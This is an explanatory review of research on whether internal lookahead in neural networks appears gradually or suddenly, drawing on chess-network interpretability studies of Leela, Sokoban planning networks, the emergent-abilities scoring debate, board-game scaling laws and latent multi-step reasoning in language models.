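# Does Internal Planning in Neural Networks Appear Gradually or Suddenly?

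## What internal lookahead is, and four ways it can appear

Internal lookahead is computation inside a neural network that represents future actions or words and uses them to choose the present one. Programmers have built lookahead into software by hand for decades. A conventional chess program, for example, tries a move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply. In some neural networks, training alone seems to have produced something similar. Researchers report it in networks that play chess, solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, find paths through mazes and write rhyming verse. It is much less clear whether the ability gradually grows deeper and more reliable or appears suddenly, over a short stretch of training or above a certain network size.

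The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays well even without the search program it normally uses to play out many continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the engine's neural network alone. The network takes in one board position and, in a single pass, outputs a probability for every legal move. Used this way, it still rates above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. In one test puzzle, it finds White's only winning move, which is to put a knight on g6, where a pawn has to take it and a rook can then give checkmate on h4.

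The network may represent the rook on h4 internally and use that to raise the score of the knight move. Alternatively, it may have learned patterns in training, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, that let it score a move from the current board without representing what follows. Either would produce the same move, so evidence to distinguish them has to come from inside the network.

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the old ones using parameters, which stay fixed once training has ended. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Leela's network has 15 layers and keeps 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what the activations for h4 encode after the tenth layer. Training starts from random parameters. The training program measures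 the network's error on some examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Each adjustment is a training step, though for game-playing networks researchers often count moves played during training instead. A model's size is its number of parameters, which is 109 million for Leela and billions for current language models.

### Plans and search

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions. By their definition, a network causally represents its plan if a simple statistical model can extract those actions from the network's activations with sufficient accuracy, and if modifying the activations alters the plan accordingly. Experimenters can test both conditions, and a pattern of activations that meets them is a plan representation.

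Search is stricter because the network must generate several partial or complete plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. A network could extend and repair a single plan without ever comparing it with another. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their Sokoban network did no search. However, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that when two routes compete in that network, the more strongly active one suppresses the other. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead along one line of play in some positions. They did not test whether it compares several lines.

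Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define planning as requiring more than a plan representation but less than search. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They count avoiding or improving a bad plan as evidence of evaluation, so a network that repairs a single plan could qualify. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, required an explicit model of the environment that the program could consult. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement, which would have ruled out any network without such a model.

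A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its future actions are the words it has yet to write. Suppose it has to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvisation, where the model picks a rhyme such as "rabbit" only when it reaches the end of the line, from planning, where it picks "rabbit" earlier and writes the line to lead up to it.

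Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, split this kind of planning into two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words before the planned word so that it fits. For example, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because "accountant" comes next. If its representation of "accountant" makes it favour "an" over "a", the model meets both conditions. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, deleting a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" may well stop the model from writing "Austin", but "is" would have come next whatever the capital was called. That would be forward planning without backward planning. The definition of successful planning in *What's the plan?* (2026) also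 includes both conditions.

### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. Bush and colleagues used one to test whether their Sokoban network encodes, for each square of the grid, the direction in which a box will next leave it (up, down, left, right or never). They ran the network on 3,000 levels and fitted the probe to pairs of recorded activations and what the network went on to do. For each answer *k*, the probe has a list of weights *w_k* and computes a score *w_k · g*, where *g* is the list of activations at that square. It then guesses the answer with the highest score. With 32 activations and five answers, the probe has 160 adjustable numbers, which leaves it little room to memorise. The probe could still work out the answer itself from information about the board, so Bush and colleagues trained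 matching probes on the raw board and looked at how much better the activation probes performed.

A good score shows only that the information can be decoded, and the network may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on its activations at 4 could probably predict the 10 that comes three places later, because each number determines all the later ones. But the model only has to add two to the last number. It need not represent 10 internally, and 10 plays no part in its choice of 6.

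Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in a given activation. The experimenter runs the network on a "clean" input and on a "corrupted" one that differs in some detail, then repeats the clean run with one activation copied in from the corrupted run and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the output changes substantially, that activation carried information the network needed. If the output hardly changes, either the activation lacked the information or the later layers didn't depend on it, perhaps because another activation carried the same information.

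The corrupted input must be chosen carefully, because an entirely different chess position would change almost every activation and reveal nothing about lookahead in particular. Jenner and colleagues generated many small random changes, such as an added or missing piece, and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected a smaller, weaker version of Leela. Such changes should matter to lookahead but be missed by shallow pattern matching. They scored each patch by how much it lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p* is the probability the network gives that move. A fall of 2 takes a move from 50% to about 12%.

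One can also edit activations without a second input. Taufeeque and colleagues take a probe's weights *w* for, say, "up", and make the smallest change to the activations *h* that lifts the probe's score to a chosen value α:

*h′* = *h* + (*w*/‖*w*‖²) · max(0, α − *h·w*)

If the box then goes up, the network was using the direction in activation space that the probe found. Edits along the probe for which way a box will move redirected the network about half the time. A probe for which box comes next also predicted fairly well, but edits along it redirected the network only about one time in twenty.

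Hanna and Ameisen ran both kinds of test on language models that were given the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. Small nonlinear probes on the last token of the prompt could often predict the animal, though their accuracy varied by model. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The output switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they patched. This is good evidence that the probes had mostly found something the models did not rely on at that token. It is weaker evidence that the models had no plan at all, because the patch covered only one token and the models could still draw on the rest of the prompt when generating later words.

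In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish a "planning-compatible representation", which probes can detect, from a "causally active planning site", where patching redirects the output. At the line break of a rhyming couplet, they found planning-compatible representations in several large models but a causally active planning site in only one.

### What varies, and what rises

Onset is the rise of lookahead along some axis, and a claim that it was gradual or sudden is incomplete without that axis. The first axis is training steps, which researchers study by saving copies of a network during training and testing each one. The second is model size, as when Hanna and Ameisen compare language models of one family from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The third is computation per decision, which can vary in a recurrent network because it applies the same layers repeatedly and carries its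 activations from one round to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues give their network "thinking steps", in which it receives the same board repeatedly while its chosen moves have no effect. The fourth is the difficulty of the case, for instance from easy Sokoban levels to hard ones, with everything else fixed.

When lookahead increases with training steps or model size, the parameters differ from one point to the next, so the increase is about how networks acquire lookahead. When it increases with computation or difficulty, the parameters stay the same, so the increase is about when a network uses an ability it already has. An experiment can vary more than one of these factors at once. Taufeeque and colleagues plot the benefit of thinking steps against training, and the curves for hard and medium levels diverge late in the run.

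Lookahead may increase in presence, depth or reliability. Presence is whether the network has a plan representation that it uses at all. Depth is how many steps ahead the network represents. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) finds that the chess network Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, but that its lookahead varies greatly with the position. Reliability is how often, over comparable cases, the network uses lookahead and gets the answer right. A network can use lookahead without being very reliable. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes positions in which Leela's lookahead works normally along the winning line, but the network outputs a different move.

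An invented example shows how these can occur separately. A laboratory trains a puzzle-solving network for 100 million steps and runs copies saved during training on the same set of puzzles.

| Training steps | Puzzles solved by lookahead | Average depth on those puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 million | 2% | 2 moves |
| 45 million | 61% | 2 moves |
| 60 million | 63% | 3 moves |
| 80 million | 65% | 4 moves |
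| 100 million | 66% | 5 moves |

Reliability jumps between 40 and 45 million steps, while depth increases slowly from then until the end of training. With extra thinking steps, the final copy of the network solves 69% of the puzzles with one, 72% with two, 74% with three and 76% with four. Its reliability therefore rises abruptly with training but gradually with computation per decision, and either experiment alone would have shown only one of these patterns.

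An onset counts as abrupt if the rise is narrow relative to the range studied and remains so under a different measure. The leap in the table takes up a twentieth of the training run. If the laboratory had examined only the stretch from 40 to 45 million steps, with a copy every 100,000, the same rise might have looked smooth, so a claim that a rise is narrow has to state the range. Sparse sampling can make a gradual rise look abrupt. With five model sizes, nobody can locate a rise more precisely than the gap between neighbouring sizes.

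Changing the measure matters because all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. The laboratory could check for this by replacing the share of puzzles solved with a measure of how much a patch to the plan representation lowers the log odds of the right move. If that effect had been rising slowly since 10 million steps, the onset was gradual and only the score changed abruptly.

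A sudden onset would not by itself show that planners are a distinct kind of system. A kind, as used here, is a group whose members share a cluster of properties for a common reason, so that finding some of the properties predicts the rest. On a spectrum, systems differ by degree, and no dividing line is more natural than another. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues lean towards the language of kinds when they present their Sokoban network as an example of a "mesa-optimizer", a system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen write of "nascent" mechanisms and of planning abilities that models pick up task by task, which sounds more like a spectrum.

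## Test scores and the choice of measure

The easiest way to look for the onset of planning is to give models of increasing size the same test, without examining their internals, and plot their scores against the number of parameters or the computation used in training. The best-known plots of this kind show language models' scores on tasks such as arithmetic, but the debate over how to interpret them also applies to planning.

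### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In the paper's plots, scores stay near chance up to some model size and then rise well above chance. On a test built around three-digit addition and subtraction, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until 68 billion. The size at which an ability appeared also depended on how a model was built and trained. On 14 tasks, Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not.

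Wei and colleagues saw that exact-answer scoring might hide steady gains. They re-scored six of the tasks with cross-entropy, which for a single right answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer. Cross-entropy improved even among small models whose test scores were near chance. They still thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long, exactly correct answer.

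Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a model. Suppose the loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, following a power law with constants *c* > 0 and α < 0. The probability of getting one token right is then

*p*(*N*) = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α)

and if a test gives credit only when all *L* tokens are right,

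accuracy(*N*) ≈ *p*(*N*)^*L* = exp(−*L* · (*N*/*c*)^α)

The same arithmetic applies to a plan. If each of ten steps succeeds with probability *p*, the whole plan succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success per step | Steps right out of ten, on average | Three-step plan succeeds | Ten-step plan succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
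| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

As success per step rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the score for ten-step plans stays near zero. It then rises from 0.11 to 0.90 as success per step improves from 0.80 to 0.99. A researcher who scored only whole plans would see a long flat period followed by a sudden jump, while one who counted correct steps would see a steady rise.

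Under Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, a longer plan shifts the curve of score against model size to the right without making it steeper, when model size is on a logarithmic axis. If α were −0.5, a plan with ten times as many steps would need a model 100 times larger to reach the same score. Small test sets make the flat part of the curve look even flatter. A network with a 0.50 chance of success per step solves about one ten-step puzzle in a thousand, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 puzzles.

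The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, that they are equally hard, and that one wrong step ruins the plan. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is false for language models, but use it as an approximation. If a network instead gets every step right on nine puzzles in ten and every step wrong on the tenth, its success rate is still 0.90 per step, but it is also 0.90 on whole plans, where the formula gives 0.35. In that case, all-or-nothing scoring doesn't make improvement look more sudden, and a jump in the plan score would reflect a jump in success per step.

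Multiplying the chances of getting each step right still gives the exact chance of getting them all right if each chance is conditional on all the earlier steps being right. Experimenters can measure these conditional chances by supplying the correct earlier steps and asking for the next one. The third assumption fails wherever a player can recover from a mistake. In Sokoban, a player can walk back after going the wrong way but can't pull a box out of a corner.

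### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring an exact answer, scores improved steadily instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored slightly above chance on exact answers. They also found that over 92% of published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, came from two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

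Multiple-choice grading can make gradual improvement look sudden, although Wei and colleagues thought scoring could not explain the jumps there. A model gets no credit for a question until it gives the right option the highest probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a simple case in which an underlying score rises gradually with the logarithm of model size, but the benchmark result shows only whether that score has passed a cut-off, so it jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size. When Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

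They did not claim that language models can never acquire an ability suddenly. Their evidence is also sparse around the 13-billion-parameter threshold that Wei and colleagues reported for arithmetic. The four GPT-3 models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

Later tests have found bends in performance curves that remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models saved partway through training on two multiple-choice exams, using accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. All three began to improve once the model's loss on its training text had fallen below a certain value. This responds to Schaeffer and colleagues, although it plots scores against training loss instead of model size. Loss usually falls slowly as training computation grows, so a bend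 that covers a narrow range of loss may take a large amount of training.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same kind of network was trained repeatedly from different random starting points. The networks were trained on addition, then tested on numbers of unfamiliar length. As a continuous measure, the experimenters used the largest loss on any single token of the answer, computed with the correct earlier tokens in place. The runs still fell into clusters, so scoring thresholds could not fully explain the split. If larger networks succeed more often, the average over runs can rise smoothly with size even though each run either learns the method or doesn't.

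*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a small model, including word length and vocabulary, but these are statistics of language and only distantly related to planning. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a proposal by Lu and colleagues that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. A planning score could similarly rise if larger models were better at copying the pattern of a solved example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that the choice of measure accounts for some reported jumps but not all.

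### Playing strength in board games

Chess is more relevant to the question. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play it without search. Stockfish, a leading chess engine that does search, estimated the winning chances after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion examples. The networks learned to predict those estimates and played by scoring every legal move and choosing the highest-scoring one.

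| Parameters | Tournament rating (Elo) | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 million | 2025 ± 18 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | 2259 ± 16 | 94.5% |
| 270 million | 2299 ± 15 | 95.4% |

Elo is a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 200 points between 9 and 136 million parameters, and about 130 between 136 and 270 million. The margins of error are wide enough to allow a constant rate, and neither gain looks like a jump. Ruoss and colleagues write that strong play emerges only "at sufficient dataset and model scale", which is true in the sense that small networks or small training sets did worse. But their smallest network in this comparison already solved almost nine in ten puzzles, where solving a puzzle meant finding the whole sequence of moves. If lookahead appears suddenly, it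 could do so well below 9 million parameters.

One comparison in the same experiments does look abrupt. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while holding the number of parameters fixed, since a network with more layers can perform more successive steps of computation. Networks with 4 layers solved 40.5% of a smaller puzzle set and networks with 8 layers solved 79.5%, while 16 and 32 layers made little further difference. On ordinary positions, where the network only had to pick Stockfish's best move, going from 4 to 8 layers raised accuracy from 44.3% to 60.7%. The jump was much larger on the puzzles, which required a whole sequence of moves. But the result is hard to read as a clean threshold, because networks with 2 layers beat those with 4 on both tests.

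Two measures can rank the same networks differently. The 9-million network and a widely used Leela network, playing without search, solved almost the same share of the puzzles (88.9% and 88.6%), but Leela's tournament rating was 267 points higher. Part of that gap may exist because the Leela network also receives the earlier moves of the game.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, tested whether playing strength would show "spikes" as computation grew, which might mean that a network had achieved some key insight. He used Hex, in which two players place tokens on a rhombic board and try to connect their own sides, because the game gets harder as the board gets larger. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and rated 2,800 copies saved during training. He found no spikes, and once a network had begun to improve, each tenfold increase in training computation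 added about 500 Elo points until the network reached perfect play.

However, the smooth improvement began only above a minimum amount of computation, which rose fourfold with each step up in board size. Below that minimum, the networks played no better than at random. Jones fitted the curves with a flat line, a sloping line and a second flat line, so his fit changes slope abruptly where improvement starts.

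Jones's ratings also measure networks combined with search. His players used a tree search over 64 positions for each move, both in training and in the rating matches. When he later varied the size of the search, he found that ten times as much training computation could replace about fifteen times as much computation at play time. For example, a player that needed to search 60 positions per move could reach the same strength by searching four if it had ten times the training. This trade-off continued down to a search of a single position, which leaves the network to play on its own. Training had clearly replaced some of the search, but this result doesn't show whether the networks learned to look ahead or learned to judge positions so well that looking ahead mattered less.

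Later studies of this kind also found regular curves. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) refitted Jones's measurements and accurately extrapolated how strength would grow with more search at play time. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) studied Connect Four and Pentago players that were also trained with tree search. It found that ratings rise with training computation at similar rates in the two games, and that the trend holds after averaging over runs with different random starting points. Over the ranges researchers have covered, then, playing strength does not jump, except at the point where a player first gets better than random.

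### Steps that language models do not write down

Current language models often reason in writing before they answer. To measure internal lookahead, an experimenter has to prevent this and also rule out guessing. For example, naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born takes two steps, from the actress to 1984 and from 1984 to the United States, but a model might just associate an American actress with America. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore drop questions whose first and last terms might have appeared together in the training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses a stricter control, training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps,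 but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. The number of steps a model can manage therefore depends on how it learned the material.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) count steps more precisely. Their puzzle is a star-shaped graph with several branches of equal length running out from a centre. The model is given a list of the graph's connections and the end point of one branch, and it must name the first point on that branch. Every branch looks the same near the centre, so the model has to trace the connections back from the end, which takes *m* steps for a branch of length *m*. For most of the comparison, they trained each model on only one branch length and gave it no help with the intermediate steps.

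A network of 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, managed three steps and failed at four. Two much larger models, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B, reached five after further training on the puzzle. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven with its hidden reasoning switched off. Xu and colleagues could not train GPT-5.4 on the puzzle and showed it solved examples instead, so they treat seven as a lower bound. The number of steps therefore seems to grow by small increments over a very large range of model sizes. But the comparison mixes size, date and method, and three points with a change of method at the last one cannot establish a rate.

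These depths also come from a threshold. Xu and colleagues credit a model with a depth if it beats chance, by a strict statistical test, for at least one number of branches among 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. A model that is somewhat better than chance therefore gets the same credit as one that is always right. Each answer is also scored as simply right or wrong. When the larger models faced branches longer than those they had trained on, most of their mistakes were points on the correct branch, further out than the right answer, so they had traced the path part of the way back. A score that counted the distance covered would have fallen more gradually.

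The limits reflect what models discover in training more than what they can carry out. Models trained on five-step puzzles solved some eight-step ones, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps could only guess. When Xu and colleagues let models write out their steps, the models solved twenty-step puzzles after 20 training updates.

### Same score, different computation

Suppose a chess network solves 70 of 100 puzzles by recognising familiar patterns, and a network twice its size solves 72, of which 40 depend on internal lookahead. The score rises by only two points even though the larger network has a new ability. Lookahead could even appear all at once without a jump in the score, as long as it first took over puzzles that the network could already solve. Conversely, the score on a ten-step plan can rise sharply just because the network makes fewer mistakes at each step.

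*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests checking whether a claimed jump persists under a different measure, a different selection of test cases and a different prompt, and whether a mechanism inside the network changes along with the jump. The first three checks need only the network's outputs, but the fourth requires its activations and is the only one that would distinguish the two chess networks.

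## A trained chess network taken apart

Jenner and colleagues examined Leela's activations for signs of lookahead. Because the network had finished training, their experiments can show when and how far it looks ahead, but not how it learned to.

The network is a transformer, like most current language models, and it treats the 64 squares of the board much as they treat the tokens of a text. Each layer updates the activations of every square with information from the other squares. At the end, the network scores each move using the activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers similarly keep information about a later move on the squares where that move starts and ends, which gave them particular squares to test.

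### Puzzles that a smaller network fails

The study began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each puzzle has a single winning first move, and the database lists the best continuation for both sides. A "move" here means a move by one player, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves of a line and the opponent makes the second. The third move is two turns ahead of the first.

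Jenner and colleagues removed a puzzle if a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than a 10% chance to any of the solver's moves, because such a puzzle may need only pattern recognition. They also removed it if Leela itself gave less than 50% to any of those moves. When Leela misses the solution it may be looking along some other line, and nobody knows which. Finally, they required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the third move would not depend on which reply the opponent chose. These filters left 22,500 puzzles, or one in forty. (Cruz, who reused the collection, describes stricter cut-offs for the small network, 5% and 70%.)

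This selection makes lookahead easier to find, but it can't be used to estimate how common lookahead is. Leela may look ahead in many of the puzzles that the small network also solves, and it may solve some of the remaining ones with patterns that the small network never learned. The collection doesn't include ordinary positions, where several moves are about equally good. Sacrifices are over-represented. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% of the original ones.

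### From h4 back to g6

In the earlier puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6 and then giving checkmate with the rook on h4. The corrupted version, chosen to mislead Leela but not the small network, differs from the original only at the h6 square, which is on the same file as h4.

Jenner and colleagues patched one square and one layer at a time. In an early layer, patching h6 had the largest effect. In the middle layers h4 became important, and in the late layers g6 became important because the network reads the knight move's score from that square. Information about the change on h6 therefore seems to reach g6 through h4, where the rook would land two turns later.

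The average over all 22,500 puzzles follows the same sequence. Replacing the activations on the third move's target square in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves, then took the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle. Those effects average 0.55, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 37%. This is a demanding comparison because it picks the most influential square separately for each puzzle.

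The target square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. The reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or hiding the opponent's best reply from the network may not lower its evaluation of the first move.

Leela's 360 attention heads, 24 in each layer, move information between squares. For each pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one square takes from the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's, the equivalent of h4 to g6. Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a move's probability from 50%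 to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If the third move was a rook move from d4 to h4, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to any square except d4. The network could still register the move, but not what a rook on h4 would attack. They tested this on puzzles with lines longer than three moves, and it lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces in the same way made little difference.

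Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move itself. The probe starts from the target square *t* of Leela's chosen first move and gives every square *y* the score

(*U h_y*) · (*V h_t*)

where *h_y* is the list of activations on square *y*, and *U* and *V* are tables of weights that the probe learns. Apart from a constant, this is the form in which L12H12 matches one square with another. They fitted the probe to 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. With activations from layer 12, it picked the third move's target square 92% of the time. (The paper's abstract calls this predicting the move, but the figure refers to the square where the piece lands.) Probes trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters managed 15%, so most of the work must happen in the trained network and not in the probe. The 92% applies to puzzles chosen so that the third move is predictable, and it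 would presumably be lower in ordinary positions.

These results agree with one another and meet both criteria for lookahead, since the information is decodable and the network uses it. They are still weaker in one respect than the edits that sent a Sokoban box in a different direction, because a patch on h4 makes the knight move less likely but doesn't install a different plan that Leela then carries out. It could hardly do so, since the network starts afresh from the new board every turn.

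The effects are also smaller in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In these puzzles, zeroing L12H12's one special weight has less effect than zeroing all its other weights. The clearest evidence for lookahead in Leela therefore comes from puzzles with sacrifices.

### Further along the line

Cruz extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves and added 2,200 puzzles whose best line is exactly seven moves long. The count includes the move Leela is about to choose, so the seventh move is six turns ahead and is the solver's fourth.

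Probes are less accurate for later target squares than for earlier ones, and for the seventh move they do only slightly better than probes on a random network. Patching the fifth move's square has a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles, while patching the seventh has a small one. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of what the network can handle.

Some of this decline may come from the way the puzzles were chosen. For the seven-move set, Cruz required Leela to favour the listed line only up to the third move. After that, Leela may have favoured a different continuation. A probe that read Leela's own line correctly would then be marked wrong, because it was scored against the database. This would make the look-ahead limit seem shorter than it is.

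Distance also matters less than the kind of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square, numbering the squares in order of appearance. The knight sacrifice on g6 is a 112 puzzle because the pawn captures the knight there and the rook then moves to a different square.

| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the solver then moves elsewhere | Largest |
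| 123 | The three moves go to three different squares | Smaller |
| 122 | The solver's third move lands where the opponent has just moved | Smallest |

The same ordering of effects holds for the fifth move. If the opponent captures the piece that made the third move and the solver then moves elsewhere (11223), patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect. If the solver's fifth move instead captures the piece that just moved (11233), the effect almost disappears. Two puzzles with equally long solutions can differ greatly in how much the fifth move affects the choice of the first. No single number therefore describes this network's lookahead depth, and an average over puzzles depends on the mix of patterns in the collection.

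Which heads matter also depends on the type of puzzle. L12H12 matters most in puzzles with the 112 pattern, and more when the line ends in checkmate. L12H17, in the same layer, matters more in longer lines that do not end in checkmate. Cruz found no single head with a strong effect for the 122 and 123 patterns. But when L12H12 does respond to a pattern, it tends to respond the same way whether the pattern covers moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. There are exceptions, such as 12334 puzzles, where the head behaves as if the later moves were absent.

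To test whether Leela considers several lines of play, Cruz looked for puzzles where it gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, with a clear continuation after both. To keep the effects separate, Cruz also required that the solver's moves across the two lines have four different target squares and that the winning line not end in checkmate. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other line.

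Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines at once. It shows that later moves in both lines affect the choice. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so anything that lowers one candidate's probability automatically raises the other's. L12H12 also seemed to handle the two lines separately, and the results come from groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles. Leela therefore does more than follow a single line in at least some positions, but the evidence does not show that it searches in the strict sense.

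A deeper objection to all of these experiments is that Leela may have learned patterns that span several moves, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a file for a rook. Recognising such a pattern would also require information from h4. Cruz leaves open whether the behaviour is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The reuse of L12H12 at different distances and the heads that trace what a piece could attack from its future square are some evidence against a store of separate patterns. A stronger test would use positions unlike those in the training games, or chess with slightly altered rules, both of which Cruz proposes for future work. A network that works out consequences should do better on these than one that has learned only familiar combinations.

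### Solved in the middle, missed at the end

In the main experiments of both studies, Leela gets the answer right. Sandmann and colleagues looked at puzzles that it gets wrong. To get a move from each layer, they switched off whatever the later layers would add and passed the result to the part of the network that chooses moves. They then entered each layer in a tournament as a separate player.

| Move read off after | Tournament rating (Elo) |
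| --- | --- |
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Final layer | 2268 |

The rating hardly changes between layers 5 and 11, then climbs by more than 1,100 points over the last three layers. This looks like a sudden rise within the computation of a single move, and it begins at about the depth where L12H12 moves information back to the first move's square. But the part of the network that chooses moves was trained on the final layer's output. Earlier layers may contain information that this part can't use, in which case some of the jump comes from how the rating was measured.

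Sometimes a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions "forgotten puzzles". Using filters modelled on those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves. About half of the forgotten puzzles that end in checkmate are mates in two, which should require looking only two turns ahead.

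They then repeated the lookahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Probes found that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Zeroing the special weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. In one mate-in-two puzzle, it lowered the winning move's probability in the final output from 5.8% to 1.0%. Leela had lookahead information favouring the right move in these positions but chose a different one.

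It is less certain how often lookahead produced the forgotten solution. Sandmann and colleagues tested the cases where patching showed lookahead and the correct move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer. In 29.9% of them, the correct move no longer ranked first after the one weight was removed. In the other 70%, different heads may carry the same information, or simpler patterns may favour the same move.

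In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last exchange of information between squares, and Leela replaced it only in the final step, which processes each square separately. Sacrifices make up 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of cases Leela plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a preference for safe play, which Leela learned because it is right in most positions.

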